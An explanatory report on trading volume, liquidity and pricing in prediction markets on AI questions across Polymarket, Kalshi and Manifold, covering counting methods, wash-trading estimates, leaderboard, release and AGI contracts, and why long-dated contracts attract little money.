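# Trading volume and liquidity of prediction markets on AI questions

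## How do these markets work, and how is the money in them counted?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price lies between 0 and 100 cents. Some contracts concern artificial intelligence. A leaderboard contract pays if a given company's model tops a named ranking on a set date, and a release contract pays if a company releases a named model by a deadline. Milestone contracts cover achievements or their announcement, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030. AGI is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Exchanges often group related contracts under one heading, with one line per company or per date. Below, "question" means the group and "contract" means the single line.

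Journalists and forecasters quote the prices as probabilities. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* gives the usual reading, that a Yes contract priced at 40 cents implies a 40% chance. The reasoning is that someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects 60 cents back for every 40 cents spent, so they buy Yes and push the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% buys No and pushes it down. The price settles where neither side wants to trade more. It only approximates a probability, because traders with more money influence it more and a dollar due years from now is worth less than a dollar today.

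The argument also depends on how much traders can win. A trader who spots a wrong price earns only as much as other people will stake against them. This is why people often quote a sum of money next to the probability, but that sum can mean several different things.

### Three venues

Polymarket, founded in 2020, runs on cryptocurrency. Traders pay in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. Their trades settle on a public blockchain called Polygon under pseudonymous wallet addresses, so anyone can study individual trades. The main exchange operates outside US regulation. A newer US branch is regulated but much smaller, with $1.3 billion in volume in April 2026 compared with $9 billion on the main exchange, according to Pew Research Center.

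Kalshi opened in 2021 under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. Its contracts also pay $1. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses a dataset of 64.7 million Kalshi trades. AI accounts for a small share of trading on both exchanges. According to Pew, sports, politics and cryptocurrency have made up 91% of Kalshi's volume and 90% of Polymarket's since July 2024.

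Manifold, which began in late 2021, uses play money called mana. Anyone can write a question, and according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the person who writes it also decides how it resolves.

### Order books

Polymarket and Kalshi both keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A trader who posts an offer and waits is a "maker", and one who accepts a waiting offer is a "taker", terms that are also used in counting volume.

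A new contract starts with no shares. In the example from Polymarket's *How Are Prices Calculated*, one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. The offers add up to $1, so the exchange takes the dollar and issues one Yes share and one No share. An offer to buy Yes at 60 cents is therefore equivalent to an offer to sell No at 40 cents.

The percentage on a Polymarket page is usually the midpoint between the bid and the ask. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, Polymarket displays 37%, although a buyer pays 40 and a seller gets 34. If the spread exceeds 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead. In a rarely traded contract, that trade may be days old, and there may be no current offers at that price.

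Order books work badly when few people post offers. On busy contracts, market makers solve this problem by posting both a bid and an ask all day, and they earn the spread between the two. A site where anyone can write a question may not attract market makers for every question.

### Manifold's automated market maker

On Manifold, anyone can trade with a pool of Yes and No shares at a price set by a formula. *Designing Prediction Markets*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, derives the simplest version. If the pool holds *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, the probability is *n* / (*y* + *n*). If each tiny fraction of a share sells at a per-share price equal to the current probability, every trade must leave the product *y* × *n* unchanged. Manifold's own formula adds weights that depend on the starting probability, but the weights are equal for a question that opens at 50%, so the simplest version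 applies.

Take a pool of 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, ignore fees, and let someone bet 100 mana on Yes.

1. The software turns the 100 mana into 100 Yes and 100 No shares. The No shares go into the pool, which now holds 1,100 of them.
2. The product has to stay at 1,000,000, so the pool may keep only 1,000,000 / 1,100 = 909.1 Yes shares.
3. The bettor receives the rest: 1,000 + 100 − 909.1 = 190.9 Yes shares, at an average of 52.4 hundredths of a mana each.
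4. The new probability is 1,100 / (909.1 + 1,100), or 54.8%.

With a pool ten times larger, the same 100 mana buys 199.0 shares and moves the price only to 50.5%. Moving it to 54.8% would take 1,000 mana. Liquidity is how much a person can buy or sell without moving the price much.

Informed traders can also earn more from a deeper pool. A trader who correctly puts the chance at 60% and buys until the price reaches that level can expect to make about 20 mana from the small pool and about 202 from the large one. Manifold therefore treats added liquidity as a subsidy for getting a question answered, but warns that it makes a bad starting price more expensive to correct.

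### Volume and open interest in one trade

On an order book, suppose Alice pays $45 for 100 Yes shares and Carol pays $55 for the matching 100 No shares. The exchange locks the combined $100 until the event is decided, then pays all of it to whoever was right. Open interest, the number of contracts outstanding, is now 100, with $1 locked behind each. *Market Open Interest*, a reference page from the data firm Coin Metrics, defines it as a measure of the capital committed to a market, not the amount traded.

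Now Alice sells her shares to Bob for $45, Bob resells them at the same price, and so on until they have changed hands ten times. No new money has entered the locked pot, but each sale has added to volume, the running total of everything traded. The amount added depends on how trades are counted.

| What is counted | After the first trade | After ten resales |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars paid, one side of each trade (Alice's in the first) | $45 | $495 |
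| Contracts at $1 each, one side | $100 | $1,100 |
| Dollars paid, both sides added | $100 | $1,000 |
| Contracts at $1 each, both sides added | $200 | $2,200 |
| Open interest | $100 | $100 |

If the last holder and Carol then both sell their shares, the exchange cancels the paired shares and releases the $100. Open interest drops to zero, and volume goes up again.

Liquidity is how easily traders can buy or sell shares near the current price, and none of these figures measures it. Suppose Alice had wanted to sell all 100 of her shares at once and found bids for 20 of them at 43 cents and for the other 80 at 35 cents. She would have received $36.60 for shares that cost her $45, regardless of how much trading had taken place before.

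### Why published totals disagree

Pew counts every contract at $1, whatever the trader paid for it. By that measure, the combined monthly volume of the two big exchanges rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that Polymarket's own site also counts contracts and shows the total in dollars. The paper calculates that traders had exchanged 29.0 billion Polymarket contracts worth $15.5 billion by mid-October 2025. The gap is far wider for long shots. At a price of 2 cents, $20 buys 1,000 contracts, which the site records as $1,000 of volume.

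A separate error comes from how trades are recorded on the blockchain. Polymarket's exchange software writes one record for each maker in a trade and then another for the taker, covering the same shares. Many analysts added all the records together, which counted each trade twice. *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (Slivkoff, 2025) gives the example of a $4.13 sale counted as $8.26. The note discloses that Slivkoff works at Paradigm, an investment firm that holds a stake in Kalshi, but anyone can check the accounting against the exchange's public code. Slivkoff reports that several large data providers, including DefiLlama and Allium, were correcting their dashboards. A Polymarket-affiliated account replied, in a post reprinted by the crypto exchange MEXC, that Polymarket's own site had never double-counted.

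A real trade described by Slivkoff shows how much the measures can differ. A trader sold 10,000 Yes shares at about 0.9 cents each and got $90. A buyer took 3,157 of them for $28.41. The exchange paired the other 6,843 with No shares that another trader was selling, cancelled the pairs, and paid $6,781.39 of the freed collateral to the No seller. Adding up the raw records gives 20,000 contracts and $6,899.80. Only 10,000 contracts changed hands, and the dollar volume is $90 from the taker's side or $6,809.80 from the makers'. Slivkoff finds that the two sides even out over days or months for the platform as a whole, but they may never do so for a single contract that trades rarely and near zero.

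*Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) covers every trade on Polymarket's first-generation exchange, from November 2022 to its last settlement on 28 April 2026. It reports $60.9 billion of "nominal" volume and $28.6 billion of "economic" volume. The economic figure excludes all records in which either of two "relayer" addresses appears as the taker. Those addresses match the exchange contracts that Slivkoff identifies, so the filter removes duplicate taker records, but it does not remove fake trades. Economic volume was $0.04 billion in 2023, $3.9 billion in 2024, $9.7 billion in 2025 and $15.0 billion in the first four months of 2026.

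Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*. They keep the taker's record, count its dollar leg and discard the makers' records, which gives $28.41 billion for January 2024 to March 2026. This is close to Qin and Yang's $28.6 billion partly by luck, because Qin and Yang's period includes another month of heavy trading. It is better to compare it with the $32.3 billion that Qin and Yang discarded, since those are the records Mancino and colleagues kept. The difference of about $3.9 billion is roughly what April 2026 should add, given Pew's $9 billion for that month at $1 per contract, so the two datasets appear to agree. Mancino and colleagues also count dollars once for Kalshi and get $24.41 billion over the same 27 months, so their figures are the fairer basis for comparing the two exchanges.

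### Wash trading

Even a correct count includes trades that people make with themselves. In a wash trade, one person or a colluding group takes both sides, so volume rises while nobody's position really changes. US law prohibits this. According to Sirolly and colleagues, Polymarket made it easy for years by not verifying identities or charging trading fees, and users had an incentive to do it because they expected the exchange to hand out a new crypto token in proportion to past activity. Very cheap shares work best for wash trading. At a tenth of a cent each, 100,000 shares cost $100, but every time they pass between two wallets, the page adds $100,000 to the volume.

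Sirolly and colleagues look for wallets that keep closing their positions and trade mostly with other wallets doing the same. Each wallet's starting score is the share of its trading in markets where it ended with no position. The algorithm then repeatedly resets each wallet's score to the average of its starting score and its trading partners' scores, weighted by the amounts traded, until the scores settle. An honest market maker also closes positions constantly, but it trades with everybody, so the lower scores of ordinary partners reduce its own.

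The method flags nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume up to October 2025. The weekly share peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. The flagged share was 45% in sports, 12% in politics and 3% in crypto, so the platform average is a poor guide to any one AI contract. No confirmed list of wash trades exists to check these estimates against.

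Other studies report lower figures. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies the same method to contracts on whether something happens by a deadline, the form that AI release contracts take, and flags 13.8% of traded shares. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, uses a narrower test on 600 Polymarket markets and finds a median of 0.97% and a maximum of 22.2%. These figures are lower bounds because the test misses schemes that use several wallets. Qin and Yang search for closed loops of trades and find a median of zero in every category, but Sirolly and colleagues found that a loop-based method missed much of the activity they flag on Polymarket. The 25% figure may be too high for newer contracts, because Polymarket phased in taker fees between January and March 2026, which makes trading in circles costly. The same check cannot be run on Kalshi from public data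 because, as Mancino and colleagues note, its trade records do not identify traders.

### What to ask when money "backs" a price

A headline might report that $5 million "backs" a 30% chance of some AI event. If the $5 million counts contracts and most trades took place near 30 cents, the people betting on Yes paid about $1.5 million. The figure may also cover the whole question, with most of the trading on its other outcomes. It needs a date, because lifetime volume never falls, even after traders have left. If it comes from a third-party dashboard, it may count each trade twice.

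Open interest comes closest to what "backed by" suggests, because that money is locked up, but it includes bets against the event as well as bets on it. For someone using the price as a forecast, the bid, the ask and the size of the orders near them are more useful than any total, because they show how much it would cost to move the price from 30% to 40% now. That could be a few hundred dollars on a contract with millions in past volume but an almost empty order book.

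## How much has been traded on AI questions, and on which ones?

Any total for AI trading depends on which contracts count as AI. The most useful total for Polymarket comes from *Openai Markets*, a page by the data firm Struct that adds up every contract tagged "OpenAI". On 27 April 2026 it showed $251 million in volume, 4.06 million trades and 244,000 traders. The tag covers leaderboard contracts on every company, because OpenAI is one of the contenders. It also covers contracts on SpaceX's stock-market listing and on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

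On the same day, Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* tag, which has the more obvious name, showed $2.29 million and 6,250 traders. It listed only two contracts, one on OpenAI announcing AGI and one on a moratorium on AI data centers. Anyone who relied on that tag would get a total about 110 times smaller.

Other sites count far too much as AI trading. The top contract in Accrue's *AI Technology Markets* is a $73.8 million one on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and contracts on Iran and the Strait of Hormuz are not far below. The leading titles all contain the letters "ai", as in "Ukraine", "Strait" and "against", so the site probably searched for those letters.

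In March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *AI Markets*, which combines data from Polymarket, Kalshi and two smaller exchanges, listed 550 contracts with a total of $79.1 million traded. The largest included a Kalshi contract on tech layoffs ($7.5 million) and a Polymarket contract on whether anyone will acquire the AI search company Perplexity ($2.4 million). A contract on AI regulation by 2027 had $33,000. The total is well below Struct's, probably because *AI Markets* leaves out most contracts that had already closed.

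### Growth since 2023

Kalshi has offered AI contracts since 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025). By 28 August 2025, its question on the best AI at the end of that year had drawn $8.1 million. PYMNTS also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Kalshi's AI trading had grown tenfold since the start of the year. AI's share of trading on the exchange may not have grown, though. Kalshi's total monthly volume rose 29-fold, from $226 million in December 2024 to $6.6 billion in December 2025, according to *Kalshi*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

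The earliest usable Polymarket figures are for questions that closed in the winter of 2025–26. Accrue lists $2.0 million traded on *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* and $29.0 million on *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*

In the table, "not found" means that no published figure turned up. It does not mean that nobody traded.

| Date | Platform | What the figure covers | Volume | Source |
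|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Polymarket | All AI contracts; number not found | Not found | – |
| 2023–2024 | Kalshi | All AI contracts; number not found | Not found | – |
| 28 August 2025 | Kalshi | One question: best AI at the end of 2025 | $8.1 million | PYMNTS |
| 31 December 2025 | Polymarket | One question, 18 contracts: second-best model | $2.0 million | Accrue |
| 31 January 2026 | Polymarket | One question, 25 contracts: best model | $29.0 million | Accrue |
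| March 2026 | Four exchanges together | 550 contracts, including business questions | $79.1 million | PredictMarketCap |
| 27 April 2026 | Polymarket | All contracts tagged "OpenAI"; number not found | $251 million | Struct |
| Late 2026 | Polymarket and Kalshi | All AI contracts; number not found | Not found | – |
| 2023–2026 | Manifold | All AI questions; number not found | Not found (in mana) | – |

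The rows cover different things, so together they do not show a growth trend. But by early 2026, a single monthly question on Polymarket could draw more than three times the trading volume that Kalshi's year-long question had drawn by August 2025.

### Leaderboard contracts

Polymarket runs a monthly question on which company's model will be first on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Traders exchanged $22.5 million on the February 2026 question, according to Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of february*. Trading builds up as the resolution date approaches. Polyguana's *which company has best ai model end of june* shows $1.9 million traded on the whole June question as of 15 March. By 11 June, $1.82 million had been traded on the Anthropic contract alone.

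Two long shots made up 51% of the January volume. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also builds language models, drew $7.5 million, and the French developer Mistral drew $7.3 million. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together drew $5.9 million, or 20%. Google won, but its contract accounted for only $1.7 million. Fourteen of the 25 contracts, most of them placeholders with names like "Company L", had no trading.

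Meituan's contract could have reached $7.5 million in volume even if hardly anyone thought the company would win. Suppose it traded at 0.2 cents, its price in the June question on 27 April. Each Yes share would then correspond to a No share at 99.8 cents. If the $7.5 million counts contracts at $1 each, as Polymarket's own site does, the Yes side of those trades would have been worth about $15,000 and the No side about $7,485,000. The same shares may also have changed hands many times, so the amount at risk on any one day could have been much smaller.

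People have ordinary reasons to trade such a contract. Someone who buys No at 99.8 cents a month before the deadline earns 0.2% if Meituan loses, or about 2.4% a year, with very little risk. Others may be trading on price differences between equivalent positions. Only one company can win, so a No share in Meituan pays the same as a bundle containing one Yes share in every other outcome. If the bundle is cheaper, a trader can buy it, sell the No share and keep the difference. Polymarket nets positions across the outcomes of such questions, so traders do not have to lock up separate collateral for each one (Mancino et al.).

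Wash trading is also possible, since it costs least when shares are nearly worthless. Accrue gives totals without identifying the wallets involved, so wash trading cannot be confirmed or ruled out from those totals.

Struct's list from 27 April appears to show recent trading of $10,600 in Meituan's June contract, from 52 trades by 17 traders. For Anthropic, then at 43%, it shows $2,240 from 171 trades by 59 traders. The average trade was about $204 in Meituan and $13 in Anthropic. The Meituan volume seems to come from a few people trading large amounts, which would fit any of these explanations, rather than from many small bettors hoping for an upset.

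The $7.5 million is a very poor measure of how carefully traders had compared Google with OpenAI. The volume in those two companies' own contracts is a better one.

Long shots do not always attract most of the trading. In February, the contract on Google, which lost, drew $4.1 million of the $22.5 million traded. Trading on December's second-best model was fairly even, with $336,000 on Google, which won, and $285,000 on Mistral.

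### Release contracts

A release question usually has one contract per deadline, and volumes range from hundreds of dollars to about $1 million. In March 2026, PredictMarketCap showed $997,000 traded on Anthropic releasing Claude 5 by 31 March and $815,000 on the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its V4 model by 15 March.

Contracts with later deadlines usually had less trading volume. For the release of Google's Gemini 3.5, the contract for the end of March had $537,000 and the one for the end of June had $76,000. Traders put the chance of a release by the first deadline at 1% and by the second at 41%, so most of the volume was in a contract that was nearly decided. Part of the difference may be due to the contracts' ages, since exchanges often add later deadlines after the early ones have been trading for weeks.

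Some contracts don't fit this pattern. The largest contract on GPT-6, with $611,000 traded, was on whether OpenAI would release the model before the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out. Polymarket's contract on an AI industry downturn by the end of 2026 had $1.8 million in trades, compared with $264,000 for a downturn by the end of March.

Trading can grow slowly when a release is not imminent, as several snapshots of the GPT-6 question show. The total traded on a release by 30 June 2026 was $74,000 in March. By 14 June it had reached $124,322, from 687 traders, according to Struct's *Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?*. In May, PolymarketScan's *GPT-6 released by…?* showed $288,150 traded across the question's four contracts and $68,355 in "liquidity", which on these sites roughly means the value of all waiting orders, including those far from the current price. By 25 August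 the question had ten contracts but only about $56,000 in liquidity, according to Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*. Trading over the previous 24 hours came to $16,300 for the whole question, including $7,800 in the end-of-September contract and $287 in the end-of-December contract.

A model launch can bring in more trading in a day than the previous weeks did. PredictMarketCap's March list showed about $288,000 traded in total on three GPT-5.5 deadlines. In *Understanding the Market Impact of GPT-5.5 Release*, Miller (2026) reported $342,392 traded in 24 hours when OpenAI launched the model in April, with open interest of $373,497. The implied chance of a release had jumped from 61% to 86% on 23 April, so much of this trading probably happened when the outcome was nearly certain.

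### Milestone contracts

Polymarket's main AGI contract pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. Struct shows $78,000 of volume for it on 11 June 2026. The same page lists volumes for other contracts, so they can be compared on the same date, but the GPT-6 figures are from three days later.

| Contract on Polymarket | Type | Volume | Traders | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
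| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June | Leaderboard | $1.82 million | Not found | Not found |
| GPT-5.6 released by 15 June | Release | $225,000 | Not found | Not found |
| GPT-6 released by 30 June | Release | $124,322 | 687 | $18,839 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Milestone | $78,000 | 504 | $9,139 |

The Anthropic contract had 23 times the trading volume of the AGI contract. Comparing these two contracts is fairer than comparing the AGI contract with the whole January question, which includes contracts on unlikely outcomes. The AGI contract's volume was much closer to that of the release contracts. The GPT-6 contract had 1.6 times the AGI contract's volume and about a third more traders.

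By June the AGI contract was barely trading. The 25 most recent entries in its trade list covered six days and totaled less than $280, even with both buyers and sellers included. The largest entry was $104. Yes shares traded between 11.5 and 13 cents over those days, down from a displayed probability of 16% in late April.

Kalshi had more money in similar contracts. In June 2026, its three contracts on OpenAI achieving AGI had open interest of about 121,700, 93,400 and 64,300, or roughly $279,000 in locked collateral. Polymarket's $78,000 is volume, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But every outstanding contract began with a trade, so Kalshi's volume must have been at least 279,000 contracts. If Struct's figure for Polymarket also counts contracts, Kalshi's volume was more than three and a half times as large.

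Contracts on broader and later milestones attracted far less money. As of April 2026, Kalshi's contract on whether any company will achieve AGI by 2030 had attracted only about $1,500, and its bid-ask spread was 8 cents.

Spreads of that size also appear in busier AI contracts. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,365 in trading volume across eight contracts as of 4 November 2026. In the leading contract, for a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion, Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is the same as selling Yes at 62.7 cents, so the spread was 5.6 cents. The spread was 7.9 cents in the contract for $2.00 trillion to $2.25 trillion.

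### AI's share of all trading

Mancino and colleagues find that sports made up 39.5% of Polymarket's $28.41 billion in trading volume between January 2024 and March 2026, followed by politics at 29.0% and crypto at 23.9%. That leaves about $2.2 billion for everything else, including weather, entertainment, economics and AI. The next twelve tags account for $1.7 billion of that, or 6.0% of the total.

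AI questions probably made up around 1% or less of trading on Polymarket. Struct puts trading under the "OpenAI" tag at $251 million. Qin and Yang count $28.6 billion in dollars paid across Polymarket from November 2022 to 28 April 2026, almost exactly the period that Struct's figure covers. If Struct also counts dollars paid, the tag's share was about 0.9%. If it counts contracts at $1 each, the share was nearer 0.5%, because the number of contracts traded on Polymarket is close to twice the number of dollars paid. These shares are only a rough guide to AI trading, since the tag includes some contracts that are not about AI and misses some that are.

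Science and technology also makes up a small share of the number of contracts. Qin and Yang classify 3,969 of about 1,011,000 contracts (0.4%) in that category. Their sample leaves out about 285,000 contracts, either because only one side traded or because the contracts belong to questions with shared collateral, which Polymarket uses when only one outcome can win. The sample therefore probably excludes the monthly leaderboard contracts. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) uses broader categories and finds 20,330 science contracts, compared with 357,359 in sports and 243,242 in crypto. Neither study separates AI from the rest of science.

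Trading in a small category can be inexpensive. Qin and Yang estimate how far the price of a typical trade is from the midpoint between bid and ask. The median is 1.24 cents in science and technology, compared with 1.52 in politics, 1.60 in sports and 0.69 in crypto.

The industry has since grown so fast that the spring figures for AI are hard to put in context. Polymarket's cumulative total had reached $41.3 billion by 15 August 2026, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports figures from the investment firm a16z crypto for all exchanges in October. Traders paid $22.7 billion for 123.6 billion contracts, an average of about 18 cents each, and open interest was $3.1 billion.

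Much of the growth has little to do with forecasting AI. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts Kalshi's third-quarter volume at about $142 billion. About $68 billion of that was parlays, which are bets that pay only if several events all happen. a16z crypto's *Charts* (2026) reports $3.6 billion a week in trading outside sports during the football World Cup, but that figure combines politics, economics and current events, so it doesn't measure AI trading.

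For comparison, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports $2.7 billion traded on the US midterms up to 4 November, about 93 times the volume on the January leaderboard question. The 2028 presidential race had already drawn $3.1 billion with two years to go, so distant events can evidently attract heavy trading when enough people care about them.

### Manifold

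AI is much more prominent on Manifold. Accrue's *Manifold Markets* covers 185,260 questions on all subjects and ranks them by mana traded. The sixth-ranked question, by the blogger Scott Alexander, is whether an AI will be able to generate a full, high-quality movie from a prompt in early 2028. It had 4,463 traders and 12.2 million mana traded. The top question, on the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, had 8,300 traders and 75.1 million mana. Accrue puts a dollar sign before these amounts, but they are in mana.

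The number of traders is a better measure of interest here than trading volume. The question ranked just above the movie question is about how much trading it will itself attract. Only 51 people traded 13.9 million mana on it, more than the 4,463 traders on the movie question did. The movie question had about nine times as many traders as Polymarket's AGI contract had in June 2026, although taking part on Manifold is free.

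Well-known questions are not typical of Manifold. The LessWrong post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* collected resolved Yes/No questions and dropped about a third of them because they had fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week.

Manifold once offered a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem for cash prizes. Cryptonewz's *Manifold Markets Review (2026)* says the site abandoned it in March 2025.

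## Why do long-range AI questions attract so little money?

A bet on a distant event ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. Suppose a contract on AGI before 2030 costs 45 cents and settles in 3.5 years, while a safe savings account pays 4% a year. Over that time, savings grow by a factor of 1.04^3.5, or about 1.147.

- A Yes share costs 45 cents, which would grow to 51.6 cents in savings. The share pays 100 cents or nothing, so buying it beats saving only for someone who puts the chance of AGI above about 52%.
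- A No share costs 55 cents, which would grow to 63.1 cents. Buying it beats saving only for someone who puts the chance of No above 63.1%, and so the chance of AGI below about 37%.

Anyone whose estimate lies between 37% and 52% does better by not trading. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) gives the general rule that if the price is *p* and money grows by a factor of *b* elsewhere, people whose estimates fall between 1 − (1 − *p*)*b* and *pb* don't trade. That band is *b* − 1 wide at any price. Here it is 14.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for a contract that settles in a month.

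Interest on the position closes the gap. At 4% a year, the holder of a Yes share collects about 6.6 cents over the 3.5 years whether or not AGI arrives. The bet then has to return only 45 cents on average to match the 51.6 cents from savings, so the break-even estimate drops to 45%. The holder of a No share collects 8.1 cents, and the break-even estimate is again 45%. This calculation assumes a risk-neutral trader, who cares only about the average return. A cautious person may still prefer savings, which can't go to zero.

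People with strong views can also expect better returns elsewhere. A trader who pays 45 cents for a contract and thinks it has a 70% chance of paying $1 expects a gain of 56%. Over 3.5 years, that is 13.5% a year, with a 30% chance of losing the whole stake. With the same edge in a leaderboard contract that settles next month, the trader would expect to gain 56% in a month and could then bet again.

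Traders can sell a contract before it settles, so someone who expects opinion to shift by next spring can buy now and sell then. But selling early requires a buyer, who faces the same wait for settlement.

### What the delay does to prices

Antweiler (2012) argues in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* that delay can also bias the price, because the two sides put up different amounts of money. At a price of 20 cents, someone who thinks Yes is two cents too cheap expects to make 2 cents on 20, or 10%. Someone who thinks it is two cents too expensive has to buy No at 80 cents and expects to make only 2.5%. If both could earn 4% elsewhere over the same period, the first will trade and the second won't. Without those No buyers, the price can drift above what traders believe on average. At 80 cents the reverse happens, so long-dated prices move towards 50%.

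The effect is strongest for unlikely events. If Yes on the AGI contract cost 10 cents, No would cost 90, and 90 cents in savings would grow to 103 cents in 3.5 years. No pays at most 100 cents, so even someone certain that AGI would not arrive would earn more by saving. When Yes costs 45 cents, the two sides cost nearly the same, so this argument implies little bias in either direction.

Page and Clemen looked for this pattern in 512,612 transactions on 1,787 contracts from the now-closed exchange Intrade. Contracts trading at 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid off 87.4% of the time. Prices were too close to 50 cents, and the bias was larger when more than 100 days remained. But most of the contracts were on sports, and they lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most, so the study provides little direct evidence about contracts that take several years to resolve.

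Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias remained. Page and Clemen suggest that bank interest may be too little for skilled traders. A trader who makes 2% per trade earns more than 10% in five trades, and gives up that return by locking the money away for a year.

The model also fails at extreme prices. With interest at 5% and a year to wait, nobody trading for profit should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that pays out $1, but some people paid more. Some of them may have been gambling for fun or trying to influence the price.

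This bias may have causes other than delay. Burgi, Deng and Whelan reproduce the pattern in Kalshi's prices by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overstate small probabilities. The stronger part of Page and Clemen's evidence for delay is therefore the link between the bias and the time remaining. But that link could also arise because traders usually know less about distant events.

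### Measuring the discount

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, try to measure the cost of delay directly. Their formula is:

price = believed probability × discount for delay

The discount factor is 1 when there is no delay and falls as the wait gets longer. The resulting shortfall in price is the settlement discount. For example, in a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, No traded at around 96 cents for months. A buyer could expect to earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year. The price could therefore be 96 cents even if traders had almost no doubt about the outcome.

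A contract may trade below $1 because settlement is far away or because traders doubt the outcome, and it is hard to separate the two effects. Gebele and Matthes take Polymarket contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven daily snapshots in a row, and drop those that later reversed sharply. For each length of time until settlement, they treat the gap between $1 and the very highest prices, where the least doubt should remain, as the settlement discount. They then divide other prices by the resulting discount factor and check whether the adjusted prices still look too low when settlement is far away.

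Before the adjustment, the gap between these contracts' average payout and their price grew by about 1.7 cents for each additional 100 days of waiting. The adjustment removed 48% to 88% of that increase, depending on how many of the highest prices were included in the estimate. The result held when the discount was estimated from one set of events and applied to another.

There are two reasons to treat these percentages with caution. Any remaining doubt about the outcome in the highest prices counts as an effect of delay, which overstates the discount. The filter also uses hindsight. It drops contracts whose favorite later collapsed, which makes the remaining favorites look underpriced. This bias is probably larger over long periods, when there is more time for a collapse, so the filter may account for part of the pattern.

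The finding doesn't carry over to AGI contracts priced near the middle, because the test covers only prices of 90 cents or more. The formula also can't correct both sides of these contracts. At 4% a year for 3.5 years, the discount factor is 0.872. Dividing the 45-cent Yes price by 0.872 gives a 52% chance of AGI, and dividing the 55-cent No price gives a 63% chance of no AGI, which add up to 115%. These are the break-even estimates from the first example, so a 45-cent price is compatible with a range of beliefs and has no single corrected value. Near the middle, delay should mainly keep people from trading, with less effect on the price.

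### Paying interest

Antweiler proposed that exchanges invest the cash they hold and pass on the returns. The two large exchanges have adopted simpler versions. Kalshi began paying 4.05% on cash and open positions in October 2024. By December 2026 the rate was 3.50%, according to Kalshi's help page. Kalshi pays interest on positions in every contract, including those on AI, but only to US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. It calculates the interest on each position's current market value, so a trader whose contract falls in price earns less.

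Polymarket has paid a 4% "holding reward" on selected questions since September 2025. In March 2026, it listed 13 eligible questions, all on politics or geopolitics, such as the 2028 US presidential election and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. No AI contract qualified. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader can hold equal amounts of Yes and No and collect the reward without betting on the outcome.

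Kalshi's rate is close to what safe cash earns elsewhere. Robinhood's *High-Yield Cash Program interest rate (APY)* lists 3.35% for Gold subscribers in February 2026. Whether the interest is enough depends on what a trader would otherwise do with the money. The table uses the 45-cent contract and assumes that its price barely changes and the interest stays in the account. The 10% row uses a typical long-run return on US stocks and ignores their risk.

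| Return available elsewhere | Who stays out, with no interest | Who stays out, with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | Estimates from 37% to 52% | Estimates from 44% to 46% |
| 10% a year | Estimates from 23% to 63% | Estimates from 30% to 57% |

Kalshi has nearly eliminated savers' cost of waiting, but people who would otherwise buy stocks still bear much of it. The spread is a separate cost. With a spread of 8 cents around a 45-cent midpoint, Yes costs 49 cents and No costs 59, so anyone whose estimate is between 41% and 49% has no profitable trade, even if waiting costs nothing.

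Paying interest does not seem to be enough to attract traders. Kalshi's contract on AGI by 2030 had drawn only about $1,500 by April 2026, a year and a half after Kalshi began paying interest. Nobody knows how much the contract would have drawn without interest, but the cost of locking up savings can hardly be the main reason Kalshi's US customers stay away.

### A simulation with AI traders

Few long contracts have paid interest from start to finish, because interest on positions is so recent. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, instead tested its effect with simulated traders. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, who started with $10,000 each. Every trader saw 200 random draws as evidence of the true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and then put their remaining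 cash into a safe asset or a risky one. Maresca varied whether the event was four days or two years away and whether positions earned interest, and ran 100 markets for each combination.

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
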